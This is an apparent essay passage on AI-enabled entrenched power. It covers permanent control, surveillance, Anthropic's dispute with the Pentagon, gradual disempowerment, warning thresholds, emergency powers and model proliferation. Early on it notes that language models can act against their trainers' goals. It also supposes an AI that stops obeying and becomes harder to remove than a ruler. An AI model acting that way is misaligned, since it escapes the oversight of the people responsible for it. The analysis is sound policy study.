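History supports the first claim, since many regimes have lasted for decades without AI. As for the second, the frontier gap is only a few months, so a lead based on models alone will be short. A lead in chips, factories and robots could last much longer.

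MacAskill describes two ways in which permanent control could coexist with rivals, allowing several dictatorships to last side by side. One is defence dominance, where holding territory is so much easier than conquering it that no state can remove another's government. The other is a treaty under which two countries build all their military and police AI to obey the agreement, and each can verify that the other has done so.

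The idea of escape velocity links the three claims. A regime might use its first secure decades to gain a technological lead, then use that lead to make its control permanent. It might therefore last indefinitely even if it lacked the means to do so when it took power.

### Reasons to doubt that control would be permanent

Current AI doesn't reliably obey the people who use it. Both sides in a recent American lawsuit accepted that large language models can act against the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk grows when they work with little supervision. A regime that plans to last a thousand years can't tolerate even rare failures. If its AI failed badly enough to end the regime once every 500 years on average, the recovery rate would be 0.2% a year. However, an AI system that stopped obeying the ruler might not give power back to anyone, and it could be even harder to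 remove than the ruler.

One objection is that ruling coalitions would still split. Someone has to write the AI's instructions and hold the passwords, and people who share these powers can quarrel. If one person holds them all, that person's death in an accident or assassination might end the regime. This objection is strongest in the early years, because an AGI might later be able to enforce whatever bargain the members had made.

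Other states would also compete. They can shelter exiles, arm opponents, supply technology and show people that life could be different. A regime with rivals therefore has to keep innovating, and each innovation may give new power to somebody inside it. Without rivals, it could stop innovating and avoid that risk. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns restricted foreign contact in the 1630s and ruled in relative peace for two centuries. In 1853 the United States, which had better technology, sent steam warships to end Japan's isolation, and by 1868 the shogunate had fallen.

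Even people who take the possibility of permanent control seriously have doubts about it. Holden Karnofsky argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might create societies that are stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case and calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* later filled in much of the technical detail but could not supply evidence about politics. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* judges the outcome less likely than some other global catastrophes, though with great uncertainty.

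*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that every totalitarian regime that has fallen did so because of outside forces, internal resistance or a gradual change in values. The objections above amount to the claim that at least one of these could still bring down a regime after AI arrives. That is a reasonable guess for the next few decades, but a much weaker one over a thousand years.

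### Evidence on AI in surveillance and repression

Governments already use AI to watch their citizens, and the best-documented cases are in China. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts that were using ChatGPT to work on a tool that searched Western social media for calls to protest about human rights in China. OpenAI's investigators believed the tool ran on Meta's open-weight Llama. In October, the company described a user with likely links to a Chinese government body who had asked for help with a proposal to track the movements of Uyghurs and other people labelled "high-risk". OpenAI could not tell whether anyone built that system. In December 2025, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute described the spread of AI through China's police, courts and prisons. It also described official work on language models that could monitor Uyghur and Tibetan speech.

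A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that Iran was using drones and facial recognition to enforce its rules on women's headscarves.

These reports show what governments want and buy, but little about whether the technology keeps them in power. The best evidence on that is an older paper, "AI-tocracy" (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. It found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. But in November 2022, crowds in many Chinese cities protested against COVID restrictions despite the cameras. The protests never came close to toppling the regime, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Police used phone data to find people who had taken part, which made joining the protests more dangerous.

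None of this measures AI's effect on how long regimes last. AI has been in wide use for about ten years, which is too short a time to tell whether it extends a regime's rule by fifty years.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

If machines replace the people who might refuse an order, perhaps the companies that supply the machines could refuse instead. Anthropic tried this in 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

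In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. He considered current AI too unreliable for autonomous weapons and doubted that such weapons would show the judgement of trained troops, though he didn't oppose them in principle. Anthropic later stated that operational decisions belonged to the military and that the company's own exceptions concerned only broad areas of use.

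Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that the military wanted mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or weapons that "operate without human involvement" (Fortune, *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands*, 2026). The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a say in how the military used its technology. Under Secretary Emil Michael recalled being told at one meeting that officials would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that a vendor the military relies on creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses.

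The government has a serious democratic argument. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a technology company, and a firm with a veto over the army would itself have the kind of control people should worry about. But refusing to sell something gives a firm much less power than a veto would. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he had many to choose from.

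The government went well beyond changing suppliers. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Three days earlier, he had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

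Two courts then reached different conclusions. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the designation, and that Michael had written "we are very close here". On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in operations. The dissenting judge replied that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

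On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018.

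Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is evidence against entrenched control in the United States, because a company could sue its government and win at least once. It also shows that a developer is a weak check on a government. The district court found that Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, or alter or shut down a model once it was deployed. Its limits existed only in a contract, and Anthropic would not have known if the Pentagon had broken it. A soldier who refuses to fire, by contrast, knows what the order is and can at least refuse to carry it out himself. The Pentagon also had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI, so one company's refusal could hardly stop a determined government.

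Courts may also be slow to help when it matters most. In April the appeals court had declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. The same reasoning could apply to a government trying to entrench itself, since it might well be at war.

### Assigning a probability that control never ends

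The cost formula uses p, the probability that entrenched control never ends once it exists. Caplan's 5% is instead the probability that a world government emerges and lasts at least a thousand years. One way to estimate p is to multiply the probabilities of the conditions that permanence requires, each estimated assuming the earlier ones hold. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Condition | Sceptic | Middle | Pessimist |
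|---|---|---|---|
| AI keeps serving the same aims | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| No outside rival can end the arrangement | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Those in charge neither split nor give up power | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| No later invention or accident ends it | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| **p** | **0.2%** | **3.8%** | **40%** |

The pessimist's answer is more than 200 times the sceptic's, although no single estimate looks absurd. Multiplying can also make p too low if people treat the conditions as independent, because an AI system good enough to meet the first would probably help meet the others. The table leaves out control by AI systems that have stopped serving anyone, which needs a separate estimate.

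How much the disagreement matters depends on the discount rate. Suppose that control, if it isn't permanent, has a 2.5% chance of ending each year, which is the historical rate of return to democracy. At a discount rate of 2%, a harm of 1 a year then adds up to a discounted total of about 22 with the sceptic's p and 33 with the pessimist's. These totals are fairly close because ordinary entrenchment already lasts for decades. At a discount rate of 0.1%, they are about 40 and 426. Someone who gives future generations nearly full weight therefore has to choose a value for p, while someone who discounts at 2% can often leave it vague.

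Observation can't settle the choice. The historical record contains no regime run by AI that can do most human work. If one appeared, an observer might start with the middle estimate, a 3.8% chance that it was permanent. At the same 2.5% annual rate for regimes that do end, it would have to survive for about 130 years before the observer should think it more likely than not to be permanent. Even then, the observer couldn't distinguish it from a regime that would fall after a thousand years.

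## Recognising the point of no return

A company that publishes a model's weights chooses when to upload them, and soon afterwards it can no longer recall them. Reviewers can test the model before the upload, and they know which company they would have to stop.

Reviewers seldom get such a clear opportunity with entrenched control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control to AI as a risk with no single agent or defining event. Rulers and companies also tend to gain power gradually, often lawfully, and each step can look too minor to forbid.

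### Lawful steps in Turkey and Ecuador

When a government weakens its country's democratic institutions, political scientists call it democratic backsliding. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) describes an increasingly common form in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their power "one by one", using votes, decrees and friendly courts.

In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election and passed more than 500 laws in its first two years. A 2004 law let prosecutors charge journalists for discussing subjects the authorities considered controversial. In 2010 voters approved two dozen constitutional changes, which let the president name 14 of the 17 Constitutional Court judges. A 2014 law gave the justice minister power over the bodies that oversee and discipline judges, and within six months more than 3,000 judges lost their posts.

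Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, had even stronger popular support. In 2007, 82% of voters backed his plan for an assembly to write a new constitution. The assembly then suspended congress and took over its work. By 2013 his party held enough seats to amend the constitution without other parties' votes. In December 2015 the legislature voted to abolish presidential term limits.

Bermeo points out that changes to electoral boundaries or voter registration may seem too obscure for people to march over. She thinks court-packing and limits on the media are probably easier to present as dangers to democracy, but when judges and journalists object, a government can dismiss them as special interests. Gradual decline therefore lacks the "bright spark" that starts a mass protest. Haggard and Kaufman (2021), in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, likewise conclude from sixteen cases that incremental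 abuses divide and disorient the opposition.

Even so, Bermeo thinks gradual backsliding is easier to reverse than a coup, because the surviving institutions can help repair the others. At the end of 2015, both Ecuador and Venezuela looked recoverable to her, because Correa had said he would not run again in 2017 and Venezuela's opposition had just won a supermajority in the legislature. Ecuador partly recovered. Correa left office, and voters restored term limits in 2018. But in Venezuela, Nicolás Maduro's government stripped the new legislature of its powers within two years.

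*Democracy in Trouble* compares democracies that survived such leaders with similar ones that did not. In the democracies that survived, the leaders lost their positions after making critical errors, such as major policy blunders. This suggests that luck mattered more than timely recognition, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to rely on warning signs.

### How small losses add up

The economist Alfred Kahn called a related problem the "tyranny of small decisions" in a 1966 essay. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells his example of a railway to Ithaca, New York, that ran in all weathers but was slow and uncomfortable. People went by car, bus or plane unless they had to take the train. The railway lost money and closed the line in May 1959, which dismayed the people who had mostly stopped using it. They had only decided how to make one journey at a time, and nobody had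 asked them whether they wanted the line to exist.

Organisations that adopt AI could make the same mistake. A hospital that rents a hosted model instead of running its own may be choosing sensibly. But if nearly every hospital does so, the engineers and suppliers they would need to run their own models may no longer be there.

Suppose that each step removes 5% of the remaining ability to dislodge a power-holder. The fraction left after n steps is 0.95^n, or about 60% after ten steps and 21% after thirty. A review that flags only losses above 10% would approve every step. Suppose also that the recovery rate falls in proportion, starting from 5% a year, the rate for the median autocratic regime since 1946.

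| Steps taken | Ability left | Loss in the latest step | Loss since the start | Average duration of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | 0% | 20 years |
| 3 | 86% | 5% | 14% | 23 years |
| 10 | 60% | 5% | 40% | 33 years |
| 30 | 21% | 5% | 79% | 93 years |

The review fails because it compares each step with the one before. If it compared each step with the starting point, the same 10% limit would stop the third step. Real steps vary in size and some are reversed, but keeping a fixed baseline requires little more than a record of the first measurement.

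### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control through small steps, even if nobody tries to take it. People influence governments and markets by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because states and companies need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour. If AI does most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies and have less reason to please its citizens, as already happens in some states funded by oil.

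Competition would make this hard to stop, since companies and countries that kept people in charge would lose ground to those that did not. Attempts to fix one problem could also worsen another. For example, if the state replaced lost wages with payments, citizens would rely on it for income at a time when it no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues believe the loss could become effectively irreversible, but they do not say where the thresholds are.

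Tom Davidson, who has worked on AI-enabled coups and is concerned about concentrated power, replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes. He argues that if people own the AI systems, people will receive the income, though perhaps very few of them. He also argues that the few dozen leaders of the main states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were losing control, and could coordinate to prevent it. He guesses that if AI does what people want, the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that doesn't do what people want.

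That is a good reply to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it does little to address entrenched control, which includes rule by a few dozen people. Davidson's other argument, that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, is more relevant here. It holds only if people still have the power to respond once they understand the problem, and in the 5% example they lose that power over time.

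People also disagree about whether leaders would notice their own loss of power. Formal authority can outlast real power. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the king no longer decides what it collects. But English kings did notice when they lost power. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, who was executed in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688.

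Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios in which humans gradually lose control include the feedback that speeds up the loss but leave out the resistance that would slow it. Textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He also expects countries with different institutions to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely. Jedlička is surely right that people would resist, but he accepts that machine-breaking often had little lasting direct effect. Strikes also depend on employers needing the strikers. Resistance might be most useful as a warning, because it draws attention to changes that would otherwise pass unnoticed.

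### Releases that accumulate and takeovers that happen in a day

Proliferation can be gradual too. Reviewers usually judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing open models, so the baseline moves with each release. If each release makes attackers 5% more capable than the last one did, none will exceed a 10% limit, but thirty of them will make attackers 4.3 times as capable. Amazon's Ergo scored below an open model already available, so it would probably pass such a review easily, and it should if the question is only what Ergo adds. To see the cumulative change, reviewers also have to compare each model with the open models and defences that existed on a fixed date.

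Developers do not always decide when their model weights are released. Meta approved researchers' access to its first LLaMA models, but the weights were then shared by torrent without its approval. A thief could also keep stolen weights secret for months, so the developer might learn of the point of no return long after it had passed.

Entrenchment can happen suddenly. Bermeo lists five elected leaders who suspended their constitutions in the 1990s, including Alberto Fujimori in Peru in 1992. Between 2000 and 2013, the only leader of a democracy to do so was Niger's president. If AI lets a small group seize power without much human help, sudden takeovers could become common again.

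### Whether institutions guard against the wrong mistake

The best evidence that reviews miss small steps comes from merger law. American companies have to notify the government before large mergers, and Congress raised the threshold for doing so from $15 million to $50 million, effective in 2001. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) found that investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. Nearly all of the increase came from companies responding to the weaker scrutiny.

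Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that more mergers do not necessarily mean less competition or worse service. Wollmann's study of dialysis clinics, *How to Get Away with Merger*, partly addresses this objection. Exempt mergers among the clinics increased concentration and worsened care, as measured by hospital admissions and deaths.

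Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had a similar difficulty with Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and had invested more than $14 billion by the time the CMA decided the case in March 2025, according to The Independent's *Competition regulator will not investigate Microsoft partnership with OpenAI*. British merger law distinguishes three levels of control: material influence, de facto control and legal control. A company has to move up a level before the law treats the change as a merger, as the law firm Macfarlanes explains in *Open and Shut*. The CMA found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained de facto control, so it could not review the partnership as a merger.

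The CMA stressed that it had not cleared the partnership of all competition concerns (National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*). The CMA may well have been right that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, but under this test, influence can grow a great deal within one level of control without triggering a review.

Strict policing of obvious offences can also encourage subtler ones. Bermeo cites strong evidence that cutting aid after coups has made coups rarer. She describes research suggesting that election monitors led politicians to replace ballot-stuffing on election day with manipulation months earlier. AI developers could likewise respond to a strict capability limit by publishing several small improvements instead of one large one.

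All this supports the claim that institutions do too little to police gradual entrenchment, but the claim that they police releases too strictly is much weaker. The American government's most drastic intervention of 2026 was its June order against two closed Anthropic models, and its export rules exempt published weights.

A fair test would look for errors in both directions. For releases, researchers could study what happened after others published equivalents of models that developers had withheld. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched the restricted Mythos 5 on several hacking tests, makes such a comparison possible. If attacks hardly change over the next year, the restriction probably prevented little. If they rise, researchers will still have to separate the model's effect from that of better tools and stolen access. For entrenchment, researchers could use Wollmann's method to measure the combined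 effect of steps too small for anyone to review.

### Choosing warning signs and thresholds

A useful warning sign has to specify a measurement, a threshold and somebody who must act. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| | Releasing weights | Dependence on a company | Control by a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | How much further attackers get than with the open models of a fixed date | How long essential customers need to switch suppliers | Whether opponents can campaign, win and take office, and how many officials could refuse an unlawful order |
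| Threshold | 10% further, or any new ability that defenders cannot yet counter | 90 days, or 10% longer than at the start | A 10% loss since the start, or any cancelled election |
| Who must act | The developer and an outside evaluator, before upload | The competition authority and the largest customers | Courts, legislators and election officials whom the ruler cannot dismiss |
| Cost of a false alarm | Delayed research and defence, and more dependence on closed models | Duplicate systems and lost efficiency | Blocked reforms and critics who lose credibility |

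The measures of dependence work best as drills. A ministry will learn more by moving a service to another model for a week than by reading its contract. For society as a whole, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, the amount of money AI spends without supervision, and the complexity of new laws. None of these directly measures lost control, because people may delegate a decision and still be able to take it back. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recommends studies that follow the same systems over time, since small losses of human control may escape notice until people have already given up their authority.

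Political warning signs can appear before the law changes. Persuasion's *Telltale Signs of Democratic Backsliding* lists an imbalance between political parties first, followed by a leader's use and abuse of the law to entrench power. But backsliding in Poland and the Philippines began without that imbalance, so a government waiting for it would have missed both cases.

Whoever has to respond when the threshold is crossed must remain independent. In Turkey, the government replaced thousands of the judges who might have ruled against it. Giving several bodies the duty to respond is therefore safer, as is setting the threshold before anyone knows which ruler or company will cross it.

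The right sensitivity depends on the cost of each error. Let F be the cost of acting on a false alarm, and M the harm that acting on a true one would prevent. Action is worthwhile if the probability that the alarm is true exceeds

F / (F + M).

Suppose acting on a false alarm does 1 unit of harm. At a discount rate of 2%, a harm of 1 unit a year that lasts two years on average totals about 1.9 units, so acting makes sense if the probability of that harm is above 34%. A permanent harm of the same yearly size totals 50 units, which lowers the threshold to 2%. Both thresholds assume that acting prevents all of the harm. If acting prevents only a tenth of the permanent harm, it avoids 5 units and the threshold rises to 17%.

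A 2% threshold would produce a great many false alarms, so the first response has to be modest, such as an audit or a public hearing. Drastic responses can cause the harm they are meant to prevent. The share of successful coup-makers who presented their coup as a defence of democracy and promised elections rose from about 35% before 1990 to 85% since then. Bermeo examined twelve such coups against democracies between 1990 and 2012 and found that only Lesotho later had substantially more freedom than before.

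### Why the point may be visible only afterwards

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a loss of human control is permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A survey can measure how much influence people have today. Whether they could regain it after losing it depends on what soldiers, judges and voters would do in a crisis that has not happened yet, and often the only way to find out is to try.

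Even a successful challenge to people in power can give a false impression that their control is still reversible. Turkey's opposition won the mayoralty of Istanbul in 2019, which seemed to show that voters could still remove people in power. In March 2025 the authorities jailed that mayor, President Erdoğan's strongest rival. Historians will say that Turkey had not passed the point of no return if the opposition eventually wins the presidency, but otherwise they may date that point to 2025, 2014 or even 2010.

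Some models simply assume a point of no return. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, simulates institutions that keep diverting experts and money to the latest crisis until they no longer have the resources to rebuild their ability to govern. This takes 15 to 20 years without safeguards and 25 to 35 years with some common ones. Sahoo chose the parameters that produce these figures, so they illustrate how delay might work but don't predict when control would be lost.

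Even if a real threshold exists, measurement error could hide it. Suppose each estimate of people's ability to dislodge a ruler has a standard error of 10 percentage points. The difference between two estimates then has a standard error of about 14 points, so a loss has to reach roughly 28 points before observers can be confident it is real. If each step removes 5% of the remaining ability, that takes seven steps. If the point of no return is at 75% of the original ability, the ruler passes it on the sixth.

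A developer that openly releases a model knows almost exactly when recalling it became impossible. But other people can keep training the model, so the developer may not learn what it gave away until much later.

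## How each mistake can bring about the other

If one mistake makes the other more likely, comparing the harm each could do on its own is not a reliable way to choose between releasing a model and restricting it. Someone could use a published model to cause a disaster, and frightened voters might then accept permanent surveillance. A government that keeps the best models for itself could drive other countries to build their own and publish them.

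### Why a disaster might lead to permanent surveillance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His main example is a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and some glass. The physicists who discovered this would try to keep it secret, but colleagues would talk, spies would carry it abroad, and foreign scientists would discover it independently. After a few cities had been destroyed, people would probably support measures they had never tolerated, such as paid informants, police raids on homes and constant digital monitoring.

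Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, states cannot reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade.

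Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. He also accepts that narrower measures could deal with some black balls. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need a synthesis machine. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

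His argument implies that emergency measures could last indefinitely. If nobody ever finds a defence against a technology, the danger never passes, and a government can truthfully say every year that the emergency continues.

### Whether emergency powers outlast emergencies

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan* that governments grow like a ratchet. According to the book's publisher, the Independent Institute, he traced the growth of the American federal government to national crises that weakened the traditional barriers to it and left legacies long after each crisis had passed. An essay from the F. A. Hayek Program adds that Higgs thought a crisis has this effect only if it also changes what people believe government should do.

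The Second World War gives some support to both Higgs and his critics. Federal spending rose from about 10% of American output in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, but had fallen to about 11% by 1948. But American employers still deduct income tax from wages, a requirement Congress imposed in 1943 to help pay for the war.

Studies of many countries are just as mixed. *Crises and government* (2018) finds that governments grow in the five years after a currency crisis, and more over ten years, as the ratchet theory predicts. But the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Martin Rode point out that crises have also led to deregulation. They followed 68 countries from 1975 to 2010 and found that the response depended on the government's ideology. This research covers spending and regulation after economic crises, so it is only indirect evidence about police powers after an attack.

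### The USA PATRIOT Act

The USA PATRIOT Act is a closer precedent. President George W. Bush signed it on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and only one senator had voted against it. The act made it easier for the government to tap phones, search property and demand records. Most of it had no expiry date, but Congress set 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005 because some members feared they were acting too quickly.

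In March 2006, after two short extensions, Congress made 14 of the 16 powers permanent and kept expiry dates for the other two. One allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone, and the other, section 215, let investigators obtain business records. A third power, from a 2004 law, covered foreign suspects with no known link to a terrorist group. Congress extended these three powers six times between December 2009 and November 2019, once for four years and once for two months.

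From May 2006, the government also secretly used section 215 to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The public learned of this in June 2013 from documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave to journalists. A federal oversight board then found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, and all three powers expired in March 2020 after the House and Senate failed to agree on another renewal.

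Expiry dates therefore helped, but slowly. Congress had to keep debating only the powers that kept their expiry dates, and one of these, section 215, still lasted more than 18 years. The renewal debates did not reveal a secret programme, which became public only when someone leaked it.

The act also shows that permanent powers need not mean permanent control. Fourteen provisions have no end date, yet American voters removed the president's party from the White House in 2008, 2016, 2020 and 2024. In Germany, by contrast, the Nazi government used a fire at the parliament building in February 1933 to suspend civil liberties by decree, and the decree stayed in force until the regime fell in 1945. Egypt's government declared a state of emergency after President Sadat's assassination in 1981 and kept it until 2012. In Britain, most of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act expired on schedule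 in March 2022. Higgs's ratchet is real, but whether it leads to entrenched control seems to depend mostly on who holds the powers and whether courts and elections still work.

### The reaction to Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model nearly as capable as the best American models and much cheaper. According to *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026), the announcement rattled investors and led policymakers in Washington to talk of a crackdown on Chinese AI. At that point nobody had used the model in an attack, and Moonshot had not yet published the weights.

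The Decoder, citing a New York Times report, says officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) gives the stated aims as preventing a crippling cyberattack and preserving the American lead. Some of these proposals were a year old. The Commerce Department had reportedly drafted rules against Chinese open models in the summer of 2025, but according to The Decoder, advisers who preferred lighter regulation blocked them until Kimi K3 and White House staff changes revived the idea. Emergency measures often begin as plans that officials already had but could not get approved.

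Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) warned that a ban could "lock in dominance by OpenAI and Anthropic". According to Lawfare, a source close to the administration said that leading AI companies or their allies were lobbying for a ban on open weights. The evidence for such lobbying is thin. OpenAI signed the open letter in favour of open weights, and according to an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, nobody in Washington was trying to ban open weights in general, only Chinese models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei didn't sign, but he too opposed a ban, while conceding that it would protect his company from competition. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, he argued that a ban would miss the real threat because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

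After the industry's protests, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. Its framework for AI developers did not cover open models (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). By mid-October, the administration had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist for copying, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In November it restricted remote access to advanced American chips and servers (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026), but that rule does not apply to published weights.

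A powerful release created demand for protection within days, but companies that would have lost money defeated the most drastic proposals. Nobody knows whether they could have done so after a cyberattack that shut down hospitals.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In autumn 2026 the American government intervened before anything had been released. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they told the government. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration asked the laboratories to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. He was unsure whether every laboratory complied.

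Reuters' sources were more definite, saying that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Geo News' version of the Reuters story, reported that the agency was also considering security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography in the AI industry and a rule giving it a first look at significant code-breaking results. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements.

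Anthropic (2026) replied in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and were not publishing their methods. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two new attacks in detail, neither of which affected systems in use. The joint statement announced no pause and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) for the argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Three days later the NSA denied that it was slowing technology down and said it was helping the companies defend themselves against foreign spies, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*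 (2026).

The government has a better case here than it had against Kimi K3. The weaknesses are real, defenders need months to replace the affected systems, and a short period of secrecy could protect them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the government should decide who sees such work. But VandeHei reports that the NSA has been reviewing unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He approves, though he compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". Secret review has the same defect as the secret use of section 215, because neither voters nor courts can judge whether it is still needed.

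The request is therefore good evidence that fear of proliferation can increase government control even when no disaster has happened. It isn't evidence that the control will last, since the reported pause was only about two months old. The request also creates a new risk. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, and one of Reuters' sources said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind.

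### How control attracts theft and copying

When only a few organisations hold a capability, a thief who breaks into one of them can gain a great deal. The NSA says foreign spies are "actively targeting" AI companies' technology and people, which is evidence of attempts but not of a completed theft.

In the most damaging precedent, the NSA lost control of secret hacking tools, and they reached criminals who could never have built them. The agency had secretly collected flaws in widely used software, along with tools to exploit them. In 2016 and 2017 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published many of the tools. In May 2017 attackers used one of them in WannaCry, which spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many owners had not installed it. It is still not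 publicly known whether an insider or a foreign intelligence service took the tools.

Theft sometimes only speeds up what a rival would have achieved without it. Spies in the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb in 1949, but Bostrom cites the historian David Holloway's judgement that it would have succeeded within another year or two without them. A thief also has reasons to keep stolen weights private, just as the Soviet Union kept its bomb designs secret. The danger spreads to everyone only if somebody publishes the weights, as happened with Meta's LLaMA models.

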